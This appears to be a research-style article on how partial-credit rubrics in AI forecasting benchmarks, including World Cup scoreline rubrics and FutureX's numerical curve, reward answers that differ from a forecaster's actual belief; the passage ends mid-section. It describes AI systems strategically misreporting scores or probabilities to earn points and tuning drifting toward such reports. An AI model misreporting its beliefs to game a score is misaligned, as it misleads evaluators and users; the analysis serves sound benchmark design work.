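# Do partial-credit rubrics in AI forecasting benchmarks reward strategic misreporting?

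## What makes a scoring rule reward misreporting?

Forecasting benchmarks test AI systems on questions about events whose outcomes the system should not yet know, such as who wins an election or how a football match ends. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the system's answer against it. Many benchmarks use partial-credit rubrics, which give full marks for an exact answer and a hand-picked fraction of the marks for a close one, since a near miss seems to deserve more than a wild one. But anyone who wants a high score can also use the formula to work out which answer to submit, and that answer may differ from the one the question asks for.

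In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters could let the scoring system determine their forecasts by "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would score than to predict the weather.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Her client asks for that probability and tells her the penalty will be the distance between her answer and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she says 0.7, her penalty is 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't, which by her own odds averages 0.42. If she says 1, her penalty is 0 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 0.30. She therefore expects a lower penalty for claiming to be certain of rain than for reporting what she believes.

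### Belief, report and expected score

The forecaster's belief is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible outcomes. Her report is whatever she submits. For a yes/no question, write $q$ for the probability she privately gives to "yes", $p$ for the probability she states, and $y$ for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A scoring rule is a formula $S(p, y)$ that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Before the event she can only work with the expected score, the average over outcomes weighted by her belief:

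$$S(p, q) = q\,S(p, 1) + (1-q)\,S(p, 0).$$

Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that $q$ is sometimes misleadingly called the "true probability" of the event. It is one forecaster's belief, and another forecaster may hold a different $q$ for the same event. The rest of this section therefore assumes only that the forecaster has a belief and could report it, not that she is right.

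Suppose the score is a penalty, so that lower is better, and let $S(p, q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster who believes $q$ and reports $p$. The rule is proper if $S(q, q) \le S(p, q)$ for every belief $q$ and every report $p$, meaning that no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a strictly worse expected score, so a forecaster who misreports must expect a worse score, as Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) explain in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*. A rule is improper if, for at least one belief, some other report has a better expected score than the honest one.

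The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper and widely used. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, or $(p-y)^2$. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is $-\log p$ after a yes and $-\log(1-p)$ after a no.

Scoring conventions differ in scale and direction. Brier's original formula adds up squared errors over all the categories, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern score on a yes/no question. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat them as penalties and report that most newer work does the same. Reversing both the sign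 of a score and the direction of the inequality doesn't change the incentives.

### A belief of 0.7 under four formulas

The table shows the rain forecaster's expected scores for five different reports. Accuracy is the chance that a grader marks her right, if the grader counts anything above 0.5 as "yes" and anything below it as "no". Lower is better in every column except accuracy, where higher is better.

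| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 70% |

The Brier column bottoms out at 0.7, and a line of algebra explains why. The expected Brier score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to

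$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term is the uncertainty in the event, which doesn't depend on the report. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when $p = q$. This penalty is small for small misreports. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.75 worsens their expected score by only 0.0025. Strict propriety guarantees that honest reporting has the best expected score, but the difference may not be visible in a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

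Absolute error, the client's formula, has the expected value $q + p(1-2q)$. This is linear in $p$, so the best report is 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if it is below. Jolliffe and Stephenson use this "linear score" as their example of an improper rule. Only a forecaster at exactly 50% has no reason to exaggerate, and she loses nothing by doing so, because every report has the same expected error. Squaring the error, which I suspect most people would consider a technical detail, changes the best report for a forecaster who believes 70% from 1 to 0.7.

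Accuracy gives every report above 0.5 the same 70%, so it neither rewards nor penalizes honesty within that range. A system that says 0.51 for everything it finds more likely than not ties with one that says 0.99, and with one that gives its actual probabilities. This makes accuracy proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery show for what they call the zero-one score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) object on these grounds to papers that use accuracy to grade large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). They would keep it as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes/no questions.

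All of this assumes that the forecaster cares about her expected score, but someone who wants to finish first may not. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest as saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Suppose ten questions all resolve "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" if it loses, and the party has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 0.5 to all ten and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who answers 1 to all ten has an expected score of 0.5, which is twice as bad, but also has a 50% chance of a perfect score and first place. The Brier score is still strictly proper here, but the prize for coming first acts as a second scoring rule that is not strictly proper.

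### Why a single answer is a different case

Most partial-credit rubrics ask for one scoreline, one number or one list rather than probabilities. The definition of propriety doesn't apply to these rubrics, because it compares every possible report with the report $p = q$, and a forecaster who can submit only a single answer cannot report $q$. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) distinguishes scoring rules, which grade a probability distribution against an outcome, from scoring functions, which grade a single value against an outcome.

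A single-answer rubric has a best report, which is the answer with the best expected score under the forecaster's belief. Decision theorists call it the Bayes act. The best report may or may not be the answer the forecaster was asked for.

Yes/no weather warnings show that the best forecast to report can depend on the scoring measure as well as on the forecaster's belief. In *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, Wilson and Ebert give the probability above which a forecaster should say "yes" to do best on each of several common measures. For accuracy, the threshold is 0.5. For the hit rate, the share of actual events that the forecaster warned of, it is 0, so the best policy is to warn every day. For the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that came to nothing, it is 1. A forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance of a storm should therefore say "storm" to do best on the hit rate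 and "no storm" to do best on accuracy.

Gneiting's simulation does the same for numerical forecasts. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price each day for 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean of the next day's distribution. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows and is also told which formula will be used to score the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

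| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who has no information about the outcome, scores slightly better than the statistician on absolute error. On relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast, the equally uninformed optimist beats them both, and only Mr. Bayes, who tailors his forecast to the scoring rule, does better. On absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by the outcome, the pessimist's average error is about one-eighteenth of the statistician's, and Mr. Bayes wins by forecasting one ten-billionth every day.

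The statistician reported the mean, which is the best report under squared error, but the grader used absolute error. Under that rule, the best report is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. For these lopsided prices, the median is less than half the mean.

Gneiting concludes that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and then grade it with an arbitrary error measure. The organiser must either disclose the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can work out their best report, or ask for a specific summary of their beliefs, such as the mean, and grade it with a function that suits it. A scoring function is consistent for a summary if reporting that summary gives the best expected score, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an outcome of 0 and 40% to an outcome of 10, so her mean is 4 and her median is 0. Her expected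 squared error is 24 if she reports 4 and 40 if she reports 0. Her expected absolute error is 4.8 if she reports 4 and 4 if she reports 0, so an organiser who asks for the mean but grades by absolute error rewards her for reporting 0.

In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) give actuaries the same advice: settle the target first, then pick a scoring function that is strictly consistent for it. This isn't always possible, because some summaries have no strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk. If the organiser doesn't settle the target, someone may later have to work out which summary a forecaster was reporting. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) develops statistical methods for estimating this from a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

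In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe questions the definition of consistency. He suggests that one could call the instruction consistent with the score, instead of the score consistent with the instruction. The order affects what counts as a misreport, which is a report that differs from the answer the question asks for, given the forecaster's belief. Gneiting's first remedy starts with the score, as when a benchmark publishes its rubric and asks for whatever answer scores best. Giving that answer is then not, strictly speaking, misreporting. But it can mislead readers, who will take a forecast of 0 to mean that the forecaster expects 0.

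A grader can restore propriety by asking the forecaster for her probabilities and extracting the single answer from them. Gneiting proves that the resulting rule is proper whenever the scoring function is consistent for the summary the grader extracts. With accuracy, the grader extracts the likelier outcome and ignores the rest of the report, so the rest doesn't affect the score. If the scoring function isn't consistent for the extracted summary, the guarantee no longer holds, and Hilfiker and colleagues show that measures based on the distance from the forecaster's top answer to the truth are improper.

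### Three things people call hedging

In the forecasting literature, a forecaster hedges when her forecast differs from her judgement, usually to improve a score, whereas in everyday English hedging means avoiding commitment. The rain forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 1 is hedging in the technical sense, even though her forecast is less guarded. If she reports 0.7 because she believes it, she isn't hedging in that sense, though she may sound as if she is. Wilson and Ebert note that forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities often do better on the Brier score, and they attribute this to forecasters finally being free to say what they believe.

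Misreporting is clearest when a forecaster misstates a probability, because the report can be compared with the forecaster's belief. Jolliffe sets out two maxims from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein: a meteorologist should state her true probabilities, and a meteorologist facing a particular scoring system should be expected to hedge to get the best score. Both seem right, and they conflict only under an improper rule, so Jolliffe recommends scores under which hedging gains nothing.

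It is less clear whether choosing a safe single answer counts as misreporting. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) repeats Jolliffe's argument that a forecaster's real belief is practically always probabilistic, so every flat "yes" or "no" departs from it and is in some sense hedged. That definition is too broad to be much use. The workable test is whether the answer departs from the summary of the forecaster's belief specified in the question, though, as Hogan and colleagues add, someone still has to decide whether that summary was a sensible thing to ask for.

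The remaining practice, relabelling, tests a measure against a particular record and does not involve the forecaster's beliefs. It means switching a random share of the "yes" entries in a finished record of yes/no forecasts to "no" and checking whether the score goes up. Suppose a forecaster called rain on 20 days, of which 8 were wet, and called dry on 80 days, of which 5 were wet. She was right 83 times. If all her rain calls are changed to dry, she is right 87 times. The change raises her accuracy even though it removes real information, since 40% of her "rain" days were wet, against 6% of her "dry" days. According to Jolliffe, relabelling cannot improve the proportion correct if most "yes" forecasts came true and most "no" forecasts did too.

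### Reaching the best report without meaning to

An AI system can also come to misreport without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer compares two versions of a system on old questions, graded by absolute error. On questions that come true 70% of the time, the first version reports 0.7. The second has instructions that happen to produce round, confident answers, and it reports 1. Its average error is 0.30, against 0.42 for the first, so the developer keeps the second version. He may not know that absolute error is an improper scoring rule. Over a few dozen rounds of such adjustments, the system's reports drift towards whatever values score best.

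Taggart and Loveday (2026) warn in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* that when developers select or tune weather models on verification scores, a better score can come from better information about the weather or from a shift towards the behaviour that the score rewards. Paleka and colleagues likewise say that exploiting a benchmark need not be adversarial and can be a side effect of trying to score better on it. They say it is unclear whether current language models do anything like the contest winner's trick of betting everything on one election result, because the models' forecasts are not very consistent with one another.

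A false 100% is equally bad for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, whatever its cause. But showing strategic misreporting requires evidence that the system had an estimate of something like 0.7 available and reported 1 because of the scoring formula. The score can't provide that evidence, because a system that reports 1 strategically gets the same 0.30 as one that reports 1 because it was carelessly tuned.

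## How do points for near-miss football scores change the best answer?

The best report is easy to work out in football because a forecaster's belief about a match fits into a small table of scores. In an office prediction pool, each player submits one scoreline per match, called a tip. An exact tip earns the most points, and a tip with the right winner but the wrong score earns fewer. During the 2026 men's World Cup, several research groups had language models play a similar game. Under most of their rubrics, the tip with the highest expected points often differs from the score the forecaster thinks is most likely.

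### Three rubrics from one World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches. A tip with the exact score earns 5 points. A tip with the right goal difference but the wrong score earns 2, one that gets only the outcome right (a home win, a draw or an away win) earns 1, and any other tip earns nothing. The goal difference is signed, so a 1–2 defeat doesn't match a 2–1 win.

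It is unclear how this rubric scores draws when the exact score is wrong. Suppose a model tips 1–1 and the match ends 2–2. Both scores have a goal difference of zero, so the tip earns 2 points by the paper's definition. But Schröder and colleagues say they took inspiration from Kicktipp, a German website that hosts prediction pools. The standard rule in Kicktipp's *Valuable tips for the point rules settings* has no goal-difference tier for draws, so the same tip would earn only the 1 point for the outcome. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses. Unless noted otherwise, the calculations below follow its written definition and give such a tip 2 points.

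Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants to predict the whole tournament before it began. Each prediction for the 72 group matches can earn 5 points for the exact score, plus 3 for the outcome, 2 for the winning team and 1 for the goal difference. An exact 2–1 therefore earns 11 points, and a prediction of 1–0 in a match that ends 2–1 earns 6. An exact draw earns only 9 because draws get no winner bonus. Shianifar and Faiud explain that the outcome points already cover a correct draw. But those points also cover a correct win, since getting the outcome of a 2–1 match right requires naming the winner. In effect, the rubric gives 5 points for a correct win and 3 for a correct draw, before any points for goal difference or exact score.

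Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCupArena*, tested 13 systems and used a smoother measure, which they call Scoreline. An exact tip scores 100. Any other tip scores

$$45\,I + 5\max(0,\,5-d) + \tfrac{10}{3}\max(0,\,6-t) + \tfrac{5}{4}\max(0,\,8-g).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the outcome is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other variables are the tip's errors, in goals, on the goal difference ($d$), the total ($t$) and the two teams' separate scores ($g$). The paper doesn't say how to combine the two teams' errors, so the figures below use their sum. This choice matters little because that term is worth only 10 of the 100 points.

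Suppose a model predicts a 2–1 score. If the match ends 3–1, the prediction is off by one goal and scores 90.4. If it ends 1–1, the prediction is also off by one goal but scores 45.4. A one-goal error loses about 10 points if the predicted winner still wins and about 55 if it doesn't.

### The expected points of a tip

Under SoccerArena's rubric, a tip with the exact score also has the right goal difference, and a tip with the right goal difference also has the right outcome. One can therefore rebuild the 5, 2 and 1 as a running total: 1 point for the outcome, 1 more for the difference and 3 more for the exact score. Averaging over the forecaster's belief gives

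$$E = 3P(\text{exact}) + P(\text{goal difference}) + P(\text{outcome}).$$

Each probability covers every result that meets its condition, so for a tip of 1–0, $P(\text{outcome})$ is the total probability of a home win. For a draw, the last two terms both equal $P(\text{draw})$, so the formula becomes $3P(\text{exact}) + 2P(\text{draw})$. If a non-exact draw earns only 1 point, the formula is $4P(\text{exact}) + P(\text{draw})$.

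The AI World Cup rubric needs two formulas, because of the winner bonus. A tip that backs a team has an expected value of

$$5P(\text{exact}) + 5P(\text{that team wins}) + P(\text{goal difference}),$$

and a tip for a draw has an expected value of $5P(\text{exact}) + 4P(\text{draw})$.

The most likely score maximises only the first term of these formulas. The other terms depend on the total probability of a group of scores. A tip of 1–0 also earns partial credit if the match ends 2–0, 3–1 or in any other home win, while a tip of 1–1 earns it only for other draws, most of which are rare.

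### Two close matches

For example, suppose that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events, and that the two teams score independently. A team that averages $\lambda$ goals then scores exactly $k$ with probability $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}/k!$. If the home team averages 1.4 goals and the away team averages 1.2, the most likely score is 1–1, with probability $1.4 \times 1.2 \times e^{-2.6}$, or about 12.5%. The probability of a home win is 41.6%, of an away win 32.2%, and of a draw 26.2%.

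The table gives the expected score of three tips for this match and for an even one in which each team expects 1.2 goals.

| Expected goals | Tip | Probability | SoccerArena | AI World Cup | Scoreline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 1–1 | 12.5% | 0.90 | 1.67 | 54.3 |
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 1–0 | 10.4% | 0.95 | 2.82 | 58.3 |
| 1.4 and 1.2 | 2–1 | 8.7% | 0.90 | 2.73 | 60.0 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1–1 | 13.1% | 0.95 | 1.76 | 55.6 |
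| 1.2 and 1.2 | 1–0 | 10.9% | 0.90 | 2.56 | 56.3 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 2–1 | 7.8% | 0.81 | 2.41 | 57.2 |

In the first match, SoccerArena's formula gives 1–0 an expected $3(0.104) + 0.220 + 0.416$, or 0.95 points, and 1–1 an expected $3(0.125) + 2(0.262)$, or 0.90. The best tip is therefore 1–0, though the forecaster thinks 1–1 is more likely. 1–0 is also the best tip under the AI World Cup rubric, by a much wider margin. Under Scoreline, the best tip is 2–1, the least likely of the three. Both 1–0 and 2–1 predict a one-goal home win, so their expected scores differ only in the terms for goals, and a tip with three goals is usually closer than a tip with one when the teams are expected to score 2.6 in total.

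In the even match, the best tip under SoccerArena's scoring goes back to 1–1. If the away team's expected goals stay at 1.2, it changes to 1–0 when the home team's expected goals reach about 1.3, an advantage of just a tenth of a goal.

The AI World Cup rubric favours tipping a win for one team even when the forecaster considers both teams equally likely to win. In that case, tips of 1–0 and 0–1 each have an expected value of 2.56 points, against 1.76 for the likeliest score. A tip of 1–1 would become the best choice only if the probability of a draw reached about 36%, which would make a draw likelier than either team's win. This calculation raises the probabilities of all drawn scores in proportion and lowers the rest to match. Over 24 even matches, a model that always picked a winner would be expected to score about 19 points more than one that always gave the likeliest score. For comparison,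 the ten assistants in the benchmark finished within 24 points of one another on group matches.

The rubrics differ mostly in how much credit a near miss earns compared with an exact score. Naming the right winner with the wrong margin earns 1/5 of full marks in SoccerArena and 5/11 in the AI World Cup. In Scoreline, naming the right winner but missing the score by one goal earns about 9/10. As partial credit increases, a forecaster's expected points depend less on the chance of getting the exact score right and more on the chance of getting the winner right.

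The best tip for an even match also depends on how SoccerArena scores draws, which remains unresolved. If a draw with the wrong score earns 1 point, the expected value of 1–1 falls to 0.76 in the first match and 0.80 in the second, and 1–0 is the better tip in both.

### How far to trust the examples

The Poisson model tends to predict too few draws. When *Fixing Match-Fixing* (2018) fitted such a model to 192 World Cup matches, it produced draws 21.3% of the time, while 25.5% of the real matches were drawn. The gap is only about 1.4 standard deviations, so it could be chance, and the model otherwise fitted well. But under SoccerArena's scoring, 1–0 is only slightly better than 1–1 in the first match, and the two become equal if the probability of a draw rises from 26.2% to about 27.3%. If draws are a fifth more common than the model predicts, as they were in the World Cup data, 1–1 earns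 about 1.08 points on average and 1–0 about 0.88.

The AI World Cup result is much more robust. If draws were a fifth more common, predicting 1–0 in the first match would still earn about 2.62 points on average, compared with 2.00 for predicting 1–1.

The incentive to misreport under SoccerArena's rubric is also more robust in less balanced matches. Under the Poisson model, 1–1 is the most likely score whenever each team is expected to score between one and two goals. Suppose the home team is expected to score 1.9 goals and the away team 1.1. The home team then wins 56% of the time, but 1–1 is still the most likely score, at 10.4% against 9.9% for 2–1. A tip of 2–1 earns about 1.09 points under SoccerArena's rubric, and a tip of 1–1 earns about 0.76. If draws are a fifth more common, the two tips earn 1.03 and 0.91 points, and 2–1 is still the best tip. Testing only near-even matches would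 therefore understate how much a forecaster can lose by reporting the most likely score.

Awarding more points for an unlikely outcome still doesn't make the most likely score the best tip. Kicktipp's explanation of pool settings gives an example called the "rule of nine", which awards 2, 3 or 4 points for a correctly tipped home win, depending on how close the tip is to the score, and 3, 4 or 5 for an away win. A correctly tipped draw earns 3, or 4 if the score is exact. In the match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, the best tip under this rule is 0–1, even though the forecaster thinks the away team is less likely to win. That tip earns about 1.24 points on average, compared with 1.15 for 1–0.

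### Is a tip of 1–0 a misreport?

Whether a tip of 1–0 is a misreport depends on the prompt. One version of SoccerArena's prompt instructs the model to "Choose the single most likely 90-minute scoreline first", and the other asks for probabilities first and then the single most likely score. Neither mentions the points. A model that gives 1–1 the highest probability but answers 1–0 to earn more points has therefore misreported.

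The University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence football championship*, an announcement from one of the institutions behind SoccerArena, lists the points and says that the researchers ask each model for the most likely result. Anyone who read it could work out that the question and the rubric call for different answers. A model that follows the prompt gives up about 5% of its expected points in the first match above and about 31% in the match with 1.9 and 1.1 expected goals.

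*AI World Cup 2026* is harder to judge. Shianifar and Faiud say that the prompt asked for a score, an outcome, a winner, a confidence value and brief reasoning for each group match, but not whether it also gave the points. "Predict the score" could mean the most likely score, the tip expected to earn the most points, or a typical score for a match of this kind. Gneiting's objection to asking for "a forecast" applies here too. If the prompt disclosed the points and asked for the tip expected to earn the most, 1–0 was a correct answer for an even match. If it only asked for a "score", it didn't specify which kind of answer to give, so a model that answered 1–0 wasn't departing from what was asked.

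The assistants also stated an outcome as well as a score, but the formula takes the outcome from the sign of the predicted goal difference. An assistant that thinks 1–1 is the most likely score and a home win the most likely outcome therefore has to choose which belief to report in its scoreline, and the rubric gives much more credit for a home-win scoreline.

*WorldCupArena* likewise asks for a "predicted score" and requires a written explanation of why that score fits the rest of the forecast. A forecaster who picks 2–1 because it is near many plausible results could defend it as a sensible summary of the match. But someone reading the archive later might think 2–1 was the most likely score, when two other scores in the table were more likely.

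People who play prediction games treat this kind of calculation as part of the skill. In an interview for Zeit Online's *Kicktipp* (2024), the site's Janning Vygen says that a player who wants to win a pool of 20 or more people has to take more risks, and that how to do it depends on the points rule. The players know the rule and compete under it, so nobody is misled. Some pools restrict the more repetitive strategies. Kicktipp's *ESIK Tippspiel Game Rules* let a player tip the same score or the same outcome in at most two thirds of the games on a matchday of nine or more, with 2–1 and 1–2 counted as the same score. This makes clustering harder, but it also restricts a player who honestly expects the same result in most matches.

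### Adding a Brier score to the points

Some of these benchmarks also ask for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. SoccerArena scores these probabilities with the Brier score and reports the result separately from the points. Wang, Gui and colleagues combine the two kinds of score in the core-result layer of *WorldCupArena*. This layer gives a weight of 0.35 to the Brier score for the three outcome probabilities, 0.30 to Scoreline, 0.20 to exact-score accuracy, 0.10 to goal difference and 0.05 to qualification.

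Mixing a strictly proper score with partial credit might seem to contaminate the probabilities, or else to make the tip more honest. It does neither, as long as the forecaster can fill in the two fields independently. Write $p$ for the reported probabilities and $s$ for the tip, and leave out the qualification field. The expected layer score is then

$$0.35\,E[B(p)] + E[R(s)],$$

where $B$ is the Brier part, rescaled so that higher is better, and $R$ is the weighted sum of the parts that depend on the tip. Changing $s$ has no effect on the first term, and changing $p$ has no effect on the second. The best probabilities are therefore the forecaster's actual belief, and the best tip is whatever maximises $R$. Giving the Brier part a weight of 0.9 would make a strategic tip worth less in the overall score, but it would still be the best tip.

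The other parts of the layer can change which tip is best. In the match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, 2–1 remains the best tip for the layer as a whole, with an expected 21.9 points from the tip-based parts against 21.4 for 1–1. In the even match, 1–1 is best, with 22.1 points against 21.2 for 1–0 and 20.8 for 2–1. A system therefore has to choose there between the best tip for the published Scoreline column and the best tip for the core-result layer. These figures treat the goal-difference part as all or nothing, but grading it by distance leaves the best tips unchanged.

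Scoreline gaps between systems also look larger on the leaderboard than they are. Wang, Gui and colleagues pass each system's mean through an S-shaped curve centred on 70 before publishing it. The curve keeps the systems in the same order, but near its centre a gain of one raw point becomes about five. A small advantage from choosing tips well could therefore look like a large difference in forecasting ability.

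### When the tip and the probabilities must agree

The argument that the probabilities stay honest assumes that the forecaster can choose each field separately. Suppose a benchmark rejects any answer in which the tip implies a different outcome from the one with the highest probability. In the match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, an honest forecaster would give 1–1 as the most likely score and 42% for a home win, 26% for a draw and 32% for an away win. The benchmark would reject this combination, even though both parts correctly state the same belief. Schröder and colleagues recognise that the most likely score and the most likely outcome can differ, and they don't treat a mismatch as an error.

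A forecaster facing this rule has to change one of the two answers, and changing the probabilities can lower her expected score less. Suppose a benchmark adds SoccerArena's points to a sign-reversed Brier score, so that higher is better, and requires agreement. In the even match, the best tip is 1–1, but the forecaster gives a draw a probability of only 28%, against 36% for each team. She could switch her tip to 1–0, which would lower her expected points by about 0.048. Or she could keep 1–1 and report one third for each outcome, so that a draw is tied for the highest probability, which would worsen her expected Brier score by about 0.005. Unless the benchmark gives the Brier score about ten times the weight of the points, she does better by misstating her probabilities. The Brier score is still strictly proper on its own, but the agreement rule links it to the tip, where the honest answer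 doesn't always earn the most points.

It isn't clear whether *WorldCupArena* has this problem. Its software checks that the result and the score are consistent, but the response has separate fields for the predicted result, the predicted score and the outcome probabilities. If the check compares only the first two, the predicted score doesn't restrict the probabilities, and honest probabilities score best. If it also compares the predicted score with the most likely outcome according to the probabilities, a forecaster may do better by misreporting them.

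SoccerArena has a milder version of the requirement. Its score-first prompt includes an instruction to give probabilities "consistent with that forecast", but the scoring doesn't enforce this. With web search allowed, the tip matched the outcome the model rated most likely 83.8% of the time under this prompt and 79.7% under the probability-first prompt. Average Brier scores were almost the same under both.

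*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark whose name differs from the earlier one's only by a space, asked six models to fill in seven fields for each match, including the exact score, the outcome, whether both teams would score and whether there would be more than two goals. The prompt required every field to agree with the stated score. The exact score was worth only 2 of the 16 available points, so a model aiming for points would choose its scoreline mainly for what it implied about the other six fields. In the match with 1.4 and 1.2 expected goals, 1–0 and 2–1 each earn about 3.52 expected points and 1–1 earns about 3.37, not counting the handicap and half-time fields.

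The models in that benchmark each predicted between 8 and 14 draws in a tournament that had 27, and 28% of their predicted scores were 2–1. A model could produce this pattern by choosing predictions for the points they would earn, or by picking the favourite and adding a familiar score, without any information about the points.

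## What answer does closeness credit for a single number call for?

Exact hits are common enough in football for a rubric to reward them, but they are rare for questions like the price of a kilogram of pork next Wednesday. Benchmarks with numerical questions therefore usually give credit according to how far off the answer was. Depending on how credit falls with distance, the report with the highest expected credit can be the forecaster's mean, her most likely value, or a number she is sure won't occur.

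### Tolerances and steps

The simplest scheme gives full marks to any answer within some tolerance $t$ of the outcome and nothing to the rest. The expected score of a report $r$ is the probability that the outcome falls between $r-t$ and $r+t$. The best report is the centre of the interval of width $2t$ that is most likely to contain the outcome.

If the belief is symmetric with a single peak, that centre is also the mean and the median, and the scheme does no harm. If the belief is lopsided, the centre can differ from both. Suppose a strike is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has already lasted, and a forecaster expects it to last another 10 days on average. Short durations are then more likely than long ones. With a tolerance of 2 days, the best interval runs from 0 to 4 days, so her best report is 2 days, which has a 33% chance of full marks. Her median of 6.9 days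 has a 20% chance, and her mean of 10 days has a 15% chance.

For this kind of belief, the best report always equals the tolerance. She would also answer "2 days" if she expected the strike to last 100 days, so a reader can infer the organiser's tolerance from her answer but almost nothing about the strike.

Many rubrics add a second step, such as full marks within 2 days and a fraction $c$ of the marks within 5. As with the football points, the expected score is a weighted sum:

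$$(1-c)\,P(\text{within 2 days}) + c\,P(\text{within 5 days}).$$

If $c$ is one half, the strike forecaster's best report is 5 days. As $c$ rises from zero, the best report stays at 2 days until $c$ reaches about 0.4, then jumps to 5. A designer choosing between 35% and 45% credit for a near miss is therefore also choosing whether the forecaster does best by reporting 2 days or 5.

### The FutureX curve

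*FutureX* (2025) is a benchmark that asks AI agents, meaning language models that can search the web and use other tools, several hundred questions a week about events in the coming days. For a question with a numerical answer, it replaces steps with a smooth curve. If the outcome is $Y$ and the agent's answer is $\hat Y$, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{Y-\hat Y}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),$$

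where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days, a measure of how much it has been moving around. If $\sigma$ is 5, a miss of 3 scores 0.64 and a miss of 5 or more scores nothing.

Suppose first that all the outcomes the forecaster considers plausible lie within one $\sigma$ of each other. Any sensible report is then close enough to every outcome to earn something, so the floor at zero never matters. Writing $\mu$ for the mean of her belief and $V$ for its variance, her expected score is

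$$1 - \frac{V + (\hat Y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best report is the mean, just as it is under ordinary squared error.

Once the belief is wider than that, some outcomes may earn nothing. The expected credit for a report is the sum of the probabilities of nearby outcomes, each multiplied by a weight that falls from 1 at the report to 0 at a distance of $\sigma$. Calculating this for every possible report produces a blurred copy of the belief, and the best report is at its highest point. Calculus shows that the best report also equals the average of the outcomes within $\sigma$ of it, so outcomes further away have no influence.

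One of FutureX's example questions concerns the daily value of purchases through the Shanghai–Hong Kong Stock Connect, in billions of yuan. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to 100 and 10% to 200, and $\sigma$ is 10. Reporting her mean, 110, earns zero whichever outcome occurs, while reporting 100 earns 0.9 on average. If the unlikely value were 400, the mean would rise to 130, but the best report would still be 100. That may be fine for someone who wants to know about a typical day, but it is a bad property if the forecast is supposed to warn of an extreme one.

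Beliefs wider than $\sigma$ should be common. Suppose a price moves each day by an independent random step with standard deviation $s$. Seven successive daily prices then typically have a standard deviation of about $1.15s$, but the uncertainty in a forecast seven days ahead is $\sqrt{7}\,s$, or about $2.65s$. Even someone who knew exactly how the price behaves would expect a score of only about 0.23. The belief in this example is symmetric, so its peak and mean coincide, and the best report is honest whichever of the two counts as the honest forecast. The rule distorts answers only when a wide belief is also lopsided or has more than one peak.

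The low scores on the benchmark's hardest tier are at least compatible with this. The tier covers volatile numbers and rankings and makes up 40% of the overall score. In the first results, from summer 2025, even the strongest models often scored zero on it. By March 2026, the best system compared in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored 46.8 out of 100.

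### Two equally likely values

A belief with two peaks shows most clearly how the best report can change. *FutureX* also asks about the Fear and Greed Index, a measure of the mood among cryptocurrency traders. Suppose a regulator will announce a decision before the target date, and a forecaster is sure that the index will be either 40 or 46 on that date and considers the two equally likely. Let $d$ be the gap between the two values in units of $\sigma$.

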